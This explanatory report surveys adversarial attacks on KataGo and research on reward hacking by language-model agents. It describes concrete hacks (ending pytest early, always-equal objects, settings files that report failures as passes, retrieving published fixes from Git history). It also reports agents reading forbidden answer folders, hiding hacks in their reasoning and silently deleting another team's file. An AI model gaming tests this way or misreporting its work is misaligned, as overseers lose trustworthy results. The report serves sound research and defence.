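They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program reads ahead to check those suggestions. As its developer, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the network plays better with reading than without it, so KataGo plays many games against itself with reading on and trains the network to predict the stronger play. One might expect this training to remove weaknesses, since each side is always trying to beat the other, and idealised versions of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

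Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in much the same way, with two changes. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and learned only from its own moves. When reading ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The attackers could run that network on any position but couldn't see its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the victim, so it started against older versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

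The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and repeated the attack.

The new adversary used a cyclic attack, in which it lured KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and its training took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Extra search didn't fix the problem. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, where visits are roughly the number of positions the program examines.

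The same adversary loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. This makes the result more informative, because the adversary must be exploiting something specific to KataGo rather than playing better Go overall. Human experts also learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to protect a Go program and trained new adversaries against each.

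KataGo's developer had already begun using the simplest defence in December 2022, which was to start some self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. These games made up 0.08% of self-play at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary.

For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained the victim to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

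The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that it might therefore evaluate large groups wrongly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at a top human level with 32,768 visits.

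New adversaries beat all three. By the researchers' estimate, KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defended program | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, final adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
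| After nine rounds | Cyclic, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The final adversary of the arms race won up to 90% of its games and was trained with 26% as much compute as the victim. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much, but it stopped improving when the victim searched more deeply. The defence therefore made attacks that use little compute harder, but not impossible.

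The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't involve a ring. The victim gives up two stones for no benefit, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. The mistake becomes visible within a few moves, so deeper search helps more against this attack than against the cyclic one.

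Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned several of the new attacks. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with one cyclic attack at 512 visits, but only three with a later version at 4,096 visits. Pelrine also tried the gift attack at 256 and 512 visits, but failed.

### Why training stopped the known attack but not its variants

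The defender in the arms race learned to resist the attackers it had trained against, losing only a few percent of its games to them. Training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

But rings of stones vary in length, in the shape of the group inside, in how many moves it takes to capture each group, and in whether the ring encloses a safe space of its own. If ten such features could each take three values, there would be 59,049 combinations. An adversary that finds one weakness has no incentive to find others, so it keeps playing the same few kinds of ring, and the victim encounters only those. Ordinary self-play doesn't supply the missing kinds because rings rarely occur in it.

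Tseng and colleagues found the differences between the attack variants subtle to a human eye, and a human novice can learn to defend against all of them from one explanation. The network apparently didn't learn such a general rule. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only meets opponents who reason as it does may never have to correct a way of judging groups that works in ordinary games.

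New attacks beat the patched Go programs, much as the diagonal construction beats the repaired majority predictor, but for a different reason. The construction defeats every possible repair, whereas the Go patches failed because the network generalised poorly from its examples. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and the proofs don't rule this out.

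### Later results on KataGo and other defences

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more promising design, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary, this design cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But both networks were small and had learned from human games. More importantly, the attack was fixed, and Tseng and colleagues had already shown that a defence can stop a fixed attack and still lose to an adversary trained against that defence.

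Tests outside Go support the same caution. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment with 432 attackers, each trained with different settings, and six defended agents. Few of the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were also among the strongest 5% against another. An attacker tuned for one defence may therefore make another look safer than it is.

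KataGo has released much stronger transformer networks, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. The networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked are therefore out of date. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer lost to a cyclic attack, so the change of design alone is no reason to think the new networks are immune, but only attacking them would show whether they are.

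In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", making messy moves that a program follows until it loses. The report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), doesn't identify a network or any games, so it is weak evidence about current programs.

A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo by two games to one, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't think during Shin's turns. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes how Shin, after losing the first game badly, played a large opening pattern in the second to leave KataGo less room to catch up. Shin wasn't mounting an adversarial attack, so the match shows how large a head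 start the best human needs rather than how robust KataGo is.

### When a familiar tool stops working

Even without an opponent, an environment can defeat an agent by changing. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), using a text puzzle simple enough that the right decision can be calculated exactly.

The agent has to get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, with one of two tools, say a key and a hammer. In the normal world, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In the changed world, the key never works and the hammer always does. A failure looks the same in both, so the agent can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. If a fraction ν of chests have changed, the probability that this one has, after k failures with the key, is

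π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ).

With ν at 5%, the probability π rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one try remains, the hammer succeeds with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π). The hammer is the better choice when π is above 0.44, so an ideal agent tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a script that switched tools with probability π(k). The models learned to do nearly the same, and after two failures they chose the hammer 56% of the time. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for escaping within a few moves.

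This reward made the models more decisive rather than more stubborn, even though the key usually works. For chests that change 5% of the time, they used the hammer less often after one failure (10%, down from 22%) and more often after two (77%, up from 56%). Training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

This worked only if the models already switched often enough. In another set of experiments, most of the scripted games came from a player that kept using the key until it was too late. Nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch when the training games showed a timely switch in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, but none of 90 runs did when the games showed it in at most one of every 232. Training also cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half,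 because it kept rewarding the key.

The reason is how the algorithm, GRPO, assigns credit. The model makes several attempts at the same puzzle, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. The model can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. Before each run, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated how many such groups to expect. An expected count of about 10 gave a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch, about 35 gave even odds, and about 80 gave a nine-in-ten chance.

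This explains why nine of ten runs in the experiment learned to switch with groups of 4, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 4, a run covers 25,600 puzzles, of which about 1,280 have changed. If each attempt at a changed puzzle has a 2% chance of switching in time and winning, about 8% of those groups, or 99, contain a success. In groups of 256, the same number of attempts covers only 400 puzzles, about 20 of them changed. Nearly all of those 20 groups contain a success, but that is still too few successful groups to learn from. When the runs with groups of 256 were shown the same 400 puzzles eight times each, all ten learned to switch.

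In most runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool on either all nine tested types of obstacle or none of them. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one type during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned a general habit of trying the other tool, so switching has to succeed often enough on some types of obstacle, but not necessarily on all of them, for the model to learn the habit.

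The hidden-prize proof has the same structure, since an agent that stops trying an action can't discover that it has become valuable. In the experiment, though, agents that seemed never to learn a switch may only have needed more training. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before, almost exactly the number predicted. The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training method, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters, so the threshold may be quite different for a large language model. The same reasoning should apply to an action that exploits a faulty reward, because the algorithm learns only from the score, but the researchers didn't test this.

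### Training on environments that expose weaknesses

If an agent fails in environments it rarely meets, one remedy is to generate such environments during training. In unsupervised environment design, a program called the teacher sets the free parameters of an environment, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and the agent, called the student, learns to act in the resulting environments.

In Go, the teacher's goal can be to make the student lose, because the rules keep the game fair. In other environments, a teacher that minimises the student's reward can make the task impossible, for example by walling off the exit, and the student learns nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a case of this in a game where two players share a reward for collecting coins. An adversary trained to minimise the reward stopped collecting coins, so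 every agent it tested scored zero. Adversaries with other objectives, including one based on regret, couldn't succeed by sabotage and found real weaknesses in the agents.

The teacher can instead look for the level with the highest regret, which is how much worse the student does than the best policy for that level. The student looks for the policy whose highest regret across levels is lowest. This is the minimax-regret objective. An impossible level has zero regret because no policy could do better there, so the teacher gains nothing by choosing it.

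The two objectives can favour different policies even when every level is possible. Suppose a robot has to choose between a bold and a cautious way of walking.

| Level | Bold | Cautious | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Icy floor | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Blocked exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the blocked exit included, both policies have a worst-case return of 0, so plain worst-case training favors neither. Without it, worst-case training selects the cautious policy, which guarantees a return of 2 instead of 1. But the cautious policy has a regret of 6 on the dry floor, while the bold policy's regret is never above 1, so minimax regret selects the bold policy. The bold policy is the better choice if missed opportunities matter as much as losses. If a fall on the ice would destroy the robot, the designers would have to make the return reflect that.

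*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the main guarantee that, under certain conditions on the reward, if teacher and student reach a Nash equilibrium, the student can solve every solvable level. The guarantee can't extend to the two doors, where each world is solvable but no single policy solves both. It also doesn't ensure that training will reach an equilibrium, and groups of learners often don't reach one.

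*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applies the idea to games with opponents. Its MAESTRO method keeps a population of opponents and stores, for each one, the levels on which the student has the highest regret. It has to search for pairs of opponents and levels because the opponent and the level that are each hardest on average may not be the hardest combination. During training, its laser-tag arenas gained walls and its racing tracks gained sharp turns.

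Samvelyan's MADRID uses the same measure to test an agent that has already been trained. It groups situations into 160 cells by where the ball is on a simulated football pitch, then repeatedly alters the situations in each cell and keeps those with the highest regret. It found situations in which TiZero, a strong football agent, made basic mistakes, including some with the offside rule. MADRID searches every cell, so it avoids a limitation of the Go adversaries, which each settled on one kind of attack.

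The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows the best policy for a complicated level, so nobody can calculate the regret. MADRID compares the agent with reference policies, so it can miss any weakness the agent shares with all of them. Other methods estimate regret from the student's own experience. *TRACED* (2025) describes a common estimate that averages the positive surprises in an episode, when things go better than the student predicted. A level with random rewards keeps producing them even if the student already plays it perfectly. A teacher that maximises this estimate can therefore favour levels with nothing left to teach, much as an agent trained on a proxy reward favours behaviour that the proxy overrates.

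Some researchers have replaced regret with learnability, a score that favours levels the student solves sometimes but not reliably. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score to select levels. The score suits reinforcement learning because, as in the key-and-hammer puzzle, an agent learns little from a task it always fails or always solves. But a level the student never solves gets the lowest possible score even if it exposes a serious weakness, so the teacher may not select it.

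All these methods can expose only weaknesses that appear in environments their generators can produce. For example, a teacher that moves the walls of a maze will never produce a key that stops working unless someone has made the key's reliability a parameter.

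## Experiments that measure reward hacking

The Go programs and the key-and-hammer models trained on a correct reward, so researchers could judge them by counting successes. When the reward is flawed, an agent can earn a high score by doing the task or by exploiting the flaw. To measure reward hacking, researchers therefore have the agent train or work under a scorer with a known flaw, then check the results with a stricter scorer kept separate. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the agent's success depends on the flaw.

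Suppose 70 of 100 programs pass the flawed scorer, and 45 of those 70 also pass the strict one. The other 25 are probably hacks. This count is too high if the strict scorer rejects some good programs for unrelated reasons, and too low if it shares a flaw with the first scorer.

### Stronger agents and stronger optimisation

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt used this design to study capability in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four settings: traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' networks, the length of training, the fineness of control and the quality of observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

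Sometimes the true reward dropped abruptly as network size increased. With average speed as the traffic proxy, agents with small networks let cars merge onto the highway, but agents with networks above a certain size blocked the on-ramps, as in the later experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues. Anyone who had tested only the smaller networks would have thought the proxy worked.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton varied the amount of optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model played the part of the true reward, and smaller proxy models learned from its judgements. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy. They measured its distance d from the base policy as the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

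- for best-of-n selection, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d)

Here α measures how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly its errors come to dominate. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n selection reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that point the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Larger proxy models gave higher peak gold scores. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but peaked at about the same distance, so a more capable agent was no more prone to over-optimisation here, unlike in Pan's simulations.

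Both studies needed a true reward that a computer could calculate. Coding agents add a difficulty because they may be able to access the scorer. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that the popular benchmark SWE-bench runs its tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, which a hacking agent controls. Later experiments therefore tend to count separate acts of cheating instead of plotting a smooth decline. They also involve models that have already learned many ways to cheat.

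### Impossible tasks and planted answers

ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published in 2025, takes coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test expects 2 + 2 to give 5. A correct program fails, so every pass counts as a hack and the researchers don't need a second scorer. According to *Truthgate*, models pass by modifying the tests, redefining what counts as equal, storing extra information between calls, or adding a special case for the tested input.

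*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports that four recent models hacked between 78% and 100% of these tasks. These rates are hard to interpret because, when the instructions and the tests disagree, an agent may take the tests as the better guide to what the user wants.

Roth and colleagues' own benchmark gives the agent a chance to cheat on tasks it could also solve honestly. It uses the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench, in which an agent works at a computer's command line, for example to recover a damaged database. They gave each task an extra folder containing the reference solution and the grading tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. A monitor logs every access to these files, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the agent looked. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had introduced this approach with text games.

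The researchers ran five models without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. In the first warning, they mentioned only a possible "hacking vulnerability", and in the second, a possible information leak. In the third, they told the agent not to access solutions or tests, and in the fourth, they told it not to read the folder. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

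| Model | No warning | General warning | Leak mentioned | Solutions and tests forbidden | Folder forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic test, because designers can't describe a flaw they haven't found. It roughly halved the rate for four models. The rate went up for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this could be due to chance, since each condition had fewer than 90 runs. Even under an exact prohibition, GLM-5.2 executed the planted files in one run, then noted in its reasoning that the instruction only forbade reading them.

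Roth and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, since the monitor misses any hack that doesn't access the folder. They are a lower bound only if every access should count as a hack, which is doubtful in the runs without a warning. The note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them, so it didn't deceive the user, although its score was still misleading.

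Hack rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives agents programming problems where they can easily edit the test files or write the expected answers into their programs. In the tests by Roth and colleagues, the four models that hacked most of the tasks in ImpossibleBench hacked at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench. A hack rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't measure a model's general tendency to cheat.

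In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues also compared three ways to detect reward hacking: a language model acting as judge, a check for edited test files, and extra tests that the agent never saw. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added very little.

The newest results show large differences between models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists 4.1%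 for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

### Training on a leaky scorer

A benchmark measures what a finished model does, but not whether it learned to cheat from the reward. To test this, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four small open-weight models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on 1,461 hard programming problems, using rewards from a scorer with known leaks.

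The leaky scorer was pytest, a standard tool for testing Python programs, which both runs the submitted code and loads files submitted with it. This allows at least three hacks:

1. The program can end the test session early with a code that signals success.
2. It can return an object that claims to be equal to anything, so any comparison with the right answer succeeds.
3. It can include a settings file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed.

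The strict scorer runs the program separately, converts its output to text and compares that text with the expected answer. All three hacks fail this check. Hu and colleagues count a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contains one of the three mechanisms, passes the leaky scorer and fails the strict one. The first condition excludes programs that the strict scorer rejects for some other reason.

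In one set of runs, the prompt described the hacks. The pass rate on the leaky scorer rose during training for all four models, while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Telling the models not to hack delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. In a second set, the prompt didn't mention hacking, but the models had previously trained on documents about the testing environment. All four again learned to hack, though one did so later and less often.

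Some of the Qwen models' programs passed even the strict scorer mainly because they contained the expected answers to particular test cases. The strict scorer uses the same test inputs as the leaky one, so it can't distinguish a memorised answer from a computed one. It is a better proxy for the true reward than pytest, but it is still imperfect.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably show what they had done. For the two Qwen models, the reasoning concealed about 30% of confirmed hacks or presented them as legitimate. For Llama and Gemma, the figure was nearly 100%, although nothing in the reward favoured concealment. Other models' reasoning is more open about hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72% of hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale.

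### How a hack spreads between agents

Hu and colleagues then used two of the trained models as sources and tested whether other models would pick up their hacks. Each target model saw up to ten of a source's successful programs for other tasks, then wrote its own. After seeing ten programs from the Qwen source, which mostly used the settings file, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Target models picked up almost no hacks from sources that had only the document training or only the reinforcement learning.

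This is strong evidence that hacks can spread through shared code, but weaker evidence that the target models meant to cheat. A settings file looks like a normal part of a test setup, so a model may copy it as a matter of routine. The Gemma source's hack was mostly to end the test session early, which looks more unusual in a program, and it generally spread less.

A low hacking rate on the first attempt can also be misleading. When a program failed, the researchers gave the target model the error report and let it try again. GPT-5.5 then hacked in 24.9% of the tasks it had initially failed.

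A hack can persist after its source has left, as an infection does. Suppose each agent sees k passing programs from the agent before it, and a small share x of these contain a hack. The chance of seeing one is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent who sees exactly one hacked program hacks in turn, and u the probability that an agent who sees none solves the task honestly. New hacks then appear at a rate of about kxθ and honest passes at a rate of about u, so the share of hacks among passing programs changes from x to roughly R × x, where

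R = kθ/u.

With five examples and a θ of 0.1, R is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, and hacking dies out. If they solve 30%, R is 1.67 and hacking spreads even if it starts out rare. This explains why the researchers saw hacks persist mainly on hard tasks, where there were few honest solutions to dilute them. In some chains of Gemini agents, later agents hacked more often and justified it more persuasively in their code comments.

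Hacks also spread from plans to programs. When the Qwen source wrote only the plans, other models sometimes implemented the hacks it suggested. The rate ranged from 2% to 41% when both planner and programmer could revise their work, and never exceeded 1% with an untrained planner. Asking a programmer to review its own work reduced hacking in every model tested. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some honest solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the program had passed the leaky test.

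### Teaching a model not to cheat

Companies also train their models to follow written principles, which is called character training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested whether this protects a model that later trains on a faulty reward. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a constitution with five rules. Three required it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were preferences for America and for certain cheeses, which made it easy to check that the training had worked.

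The researchers then trained the models in coding environments that rewarded hacking, and measured how often they hacked on ImpossibleBench tasks. Without character training, the hack rate on one half of the benchmark rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack. Of the two constitutions compared, one told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and the other based the remaining rules on the preference for America. Hack rates differed no more between the two constitutions than between repeated training runs.

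Rewarding good conduct at the same time didn't help either. In some runs, about a quarter of the training consisted of questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, but the models hacked just as much. The questions were short conversations and the hacking took place in long coding sessions, so the models apparently learned different habits for each. Character training did have a lasting effect on short written tasks that were unlike the coding environments. On those tasks, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original model.

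Character training may also have made some hacks harder to catch. On the SWE-bench half of ImpossibleBench, other language models monitoring for hacks detected a smaller share of those by the character-trained models. Khursheed and colleagues note that they tested a single small model, trained each constitution only once and made every coding environment hackable. A company's training would contain many sound environments, so its models would have more chances to be rewarded for honest work.

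### Whether hacking carries over to other behaviour

A model that learns to fool a test might have learned one trick, or it might have become more willing to break rules in general. In 2024 Anthropic described a controlled study of how reward gaming could, in principle, lead to worse behaviour. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that hacks learned in production coding environments could lead to broader misbehaviour. Hu and colleagues, who took their three hacks from that work, add that the 2025 study's models sometimes gave safe-looking final answers after misaligned reasoning.

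An Anthropic follow-up from August 2026, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, concerns a more general tendency called reward-seeking, which OpenAI defines as acting on what a model believes its grader rewards. A model that has only learned to write a false settings file is harmless without pytest, but a reward-seeker would look for a different hack wherever it expects to be graded. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the follow-up as evidence that hacking could generalise to autonomous cyberattacks, and the 2025 paper as evidence that it could generalise to sabotaging research.

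However, hacking doesn't always generalize this far. In experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, the most serious kinds of misalignment stayed near zero after models learned to hack, though rates of harmful actions in a simulated office rose slightly. One character-trained model also lied more, but it did so after ordinary bug-fixing training too, so hacking may not have been the cause. The coding environments came from work by Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt, who had also found hacking without egregious misalignment.

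The Anthropic experiments show that learning to hack can lead to broader misalignment, and the smaller ones show that it isn't enough on its own. The studies differ in their models, what the models had learned beforehand and how they were trained, so it is unclear which difference matters. One idea is that a model generalises badly because it has learned that hacking is wrong and does it anyway. If so, teaching the model beforehand that hacking is acceptable might help. But Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Jose and Stastny in which teaching a model this through documents didn't prevent broader misalignment once it learned to hack.

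Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects during training can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. The October 2026 post on localising bad behaviour proposes a method called GRAFT, which confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters that the developers delete after training. In tests on small models, deleting these parameters also prevented hacks that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

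### Flaws, capability and complexity

When researchers plant a flaw, they know what it is and can change one thing at a time, so they can identify what causes hacking. These experiments can't show how often hacking happens in ordinary use, because the researchers decide how many flaws there are and how easy they are to find. For example, Hu and colleagues put leaks in every task, and Roth and colleagues put the answers in every file system.

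Existing benchmarks contain many flaws that nobody planted. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks in which three leading models, told to look for shortcuts, found a way to pass 22% of the tasks without doing the work. This measures how common the flaws are, not how often a model would exploit them without such instructions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* comes closer to measuring that, and reports that every model the institute examined for cheating attempted it.

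The effect of optimisation pressure is the best established. Gao's team varied the pressure directly, and the leaky-scorer experiments followed the same models through training. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents tasks with available shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with a scoring function. It compared two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks, and the one with more reinforcement learning hacked substantially more often.

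The effect of capability is harder to isolate outside simulations like Pan's. Commercial models also differ in their training data, safety training and other ways, so ranking them reveals little about the effect of capability. A model may avoid a hack because its developers trained it to, or because it can't carry the hack out, as was perhaps true of some small models in the study by Hu and colleagues. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models and has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker.

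Few experiments vary the complexity of the environment. Amodei and colleagues expected in 2016 that greater complexity would increase hacking, and the lower bound of Marklund and colleagues depends on complexity. Pan's team gave some agents finer control and better observations, which they counted as capability, but these changes also gave the agents more possible policies. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder tasks, but they measured difficulty by how long models took to solve a task, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to come across the planted folder.

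The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* comes closest to testing the prediction, because it offers tasks both singly and in chains, and uses chain length to represent longer pieces of work. But longer chains can raise the hack rate even if the agent is no more likely to cheat at each step. An agent with a 1% chance of cheating at each step will cheat at least once in 18% of chains of 20 steps. A direct test of the prediction would keep the agent, its training and the number of chances to cheat the same, and vary only how many ways the environment offers to earn the proxy reward.

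## Reward hacking seen in the training and use of real systems

In most experiments on reward hacking, researchers plant a flaw that the model can exploit. Developers also find unintended flaws, often because a model has already earned reward from one during training. The best-documented cases come from training models to repair software, where a copy of the answer may still be on the machine.

### How a published fix becomes a route to reward

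To train a coding agent by reinforcement learning, developers need thousands of tasks that a computer can grade. Many come from public software projects, where programmers have already reported and fixed bugs. A repository-repair environment contains the project as it stood just before a fix, the bug report, and hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent earns a reward if its version passes. The tests don't check where the code came from, so copying the published fix earns the same reward as working out a new one.

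The fix often remains in the environment because Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, still stores it. Git saves snapshots of a project, called commits, and a branch is a named pointer to one of them. As Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually copy the whole project and reset it to the commit before the fix. Resetting moves the pointer, but the later commits, including the fix, stay in Git's storage until Git deletes them, and a few standard commands will list them. An agent may also find the fix in compiled files, in a cache of installed packages or, if it has internet access, in the project's current release.

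### Leaks that a model found during training

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model used such a leak. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on bug repairs, command-line work, office tasks and CodeWorld, a set of tasks that ask for a whole new feature. In one early run, the model used an exposed copy of the reference code in 12.33% of its attempts at CodeWorld tasks, and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

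Together, these figures imply that at most 29% of attempts earned any reward. The tasks were hard. In screening, a similar model had failed all eight attempts at 83% of them. Because honest work seldom succeeded, a shortcut the model took in one attempt out of eight accounted for more than two fifths of the successes it learned from.

The leaks took several forms. When fixing a bug in Django, a web framework, the model used one Git command to display the published fix and edited the function to match. On a CodeWorld task, it copied finished code from a folder left over from building the project. In an evaluation on FeatureBench, another coding benchmark, it took the code from a second copy of the source and repaired the broken imports. Zhang and colleagues removed these copies and protected the test files so that an agent couldn't change the tests that determined its score.

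They also had trouble with a language model that judged the office tasks. It gave full marks to an attempt in which the system had rejected 90 malformed commands over 144 turns. Two training steps later, malformed commands appeared in every attempt and in 94% of turns, and the model being trained could no longer do the tasks. The team restarted from an earlier version with a small penalty for each malformed command, but training collapsed again. Shortening the attempts didn't prevent a third collapse. The team then began to end any attempt, with no reward, at its first malformed command, and training stayed stable for the next 100 steps. Training hadn't corrected the fault earlier because the judge had overlooked it, not because the model had found a shortcut.

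### Searching for exploits until none is found

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, describes a more systematic defence in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its October report on two language models. In early experiments, its models often looked for existing fixes. For example, when the task was to repair a fault in the testing tool pytest, a model installed a later version of pytest and read the corrected code. Xiaomi's team responded in four steps:

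1. They turned cases of hacking into training examples. In each one, the model reconsiders the faulty step, writes a better one and continues with the task as specified. The model trained on these examples before reinforcement learning began.
2. They cleaned the environments. They deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that might contain the solution, along with all Git history after the starting commit. They also blocked network access and told the model not to retrieve existing solutions.
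3. They had a separate agent search each environment for remaining exploits, starting from the known ones. It found many that the team had never seen in training. The team closed them and ran the search again, which exposed more. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.
4. They kept checking for hacks throughout training. A grading model set the reward of each confirmed hack to zero.

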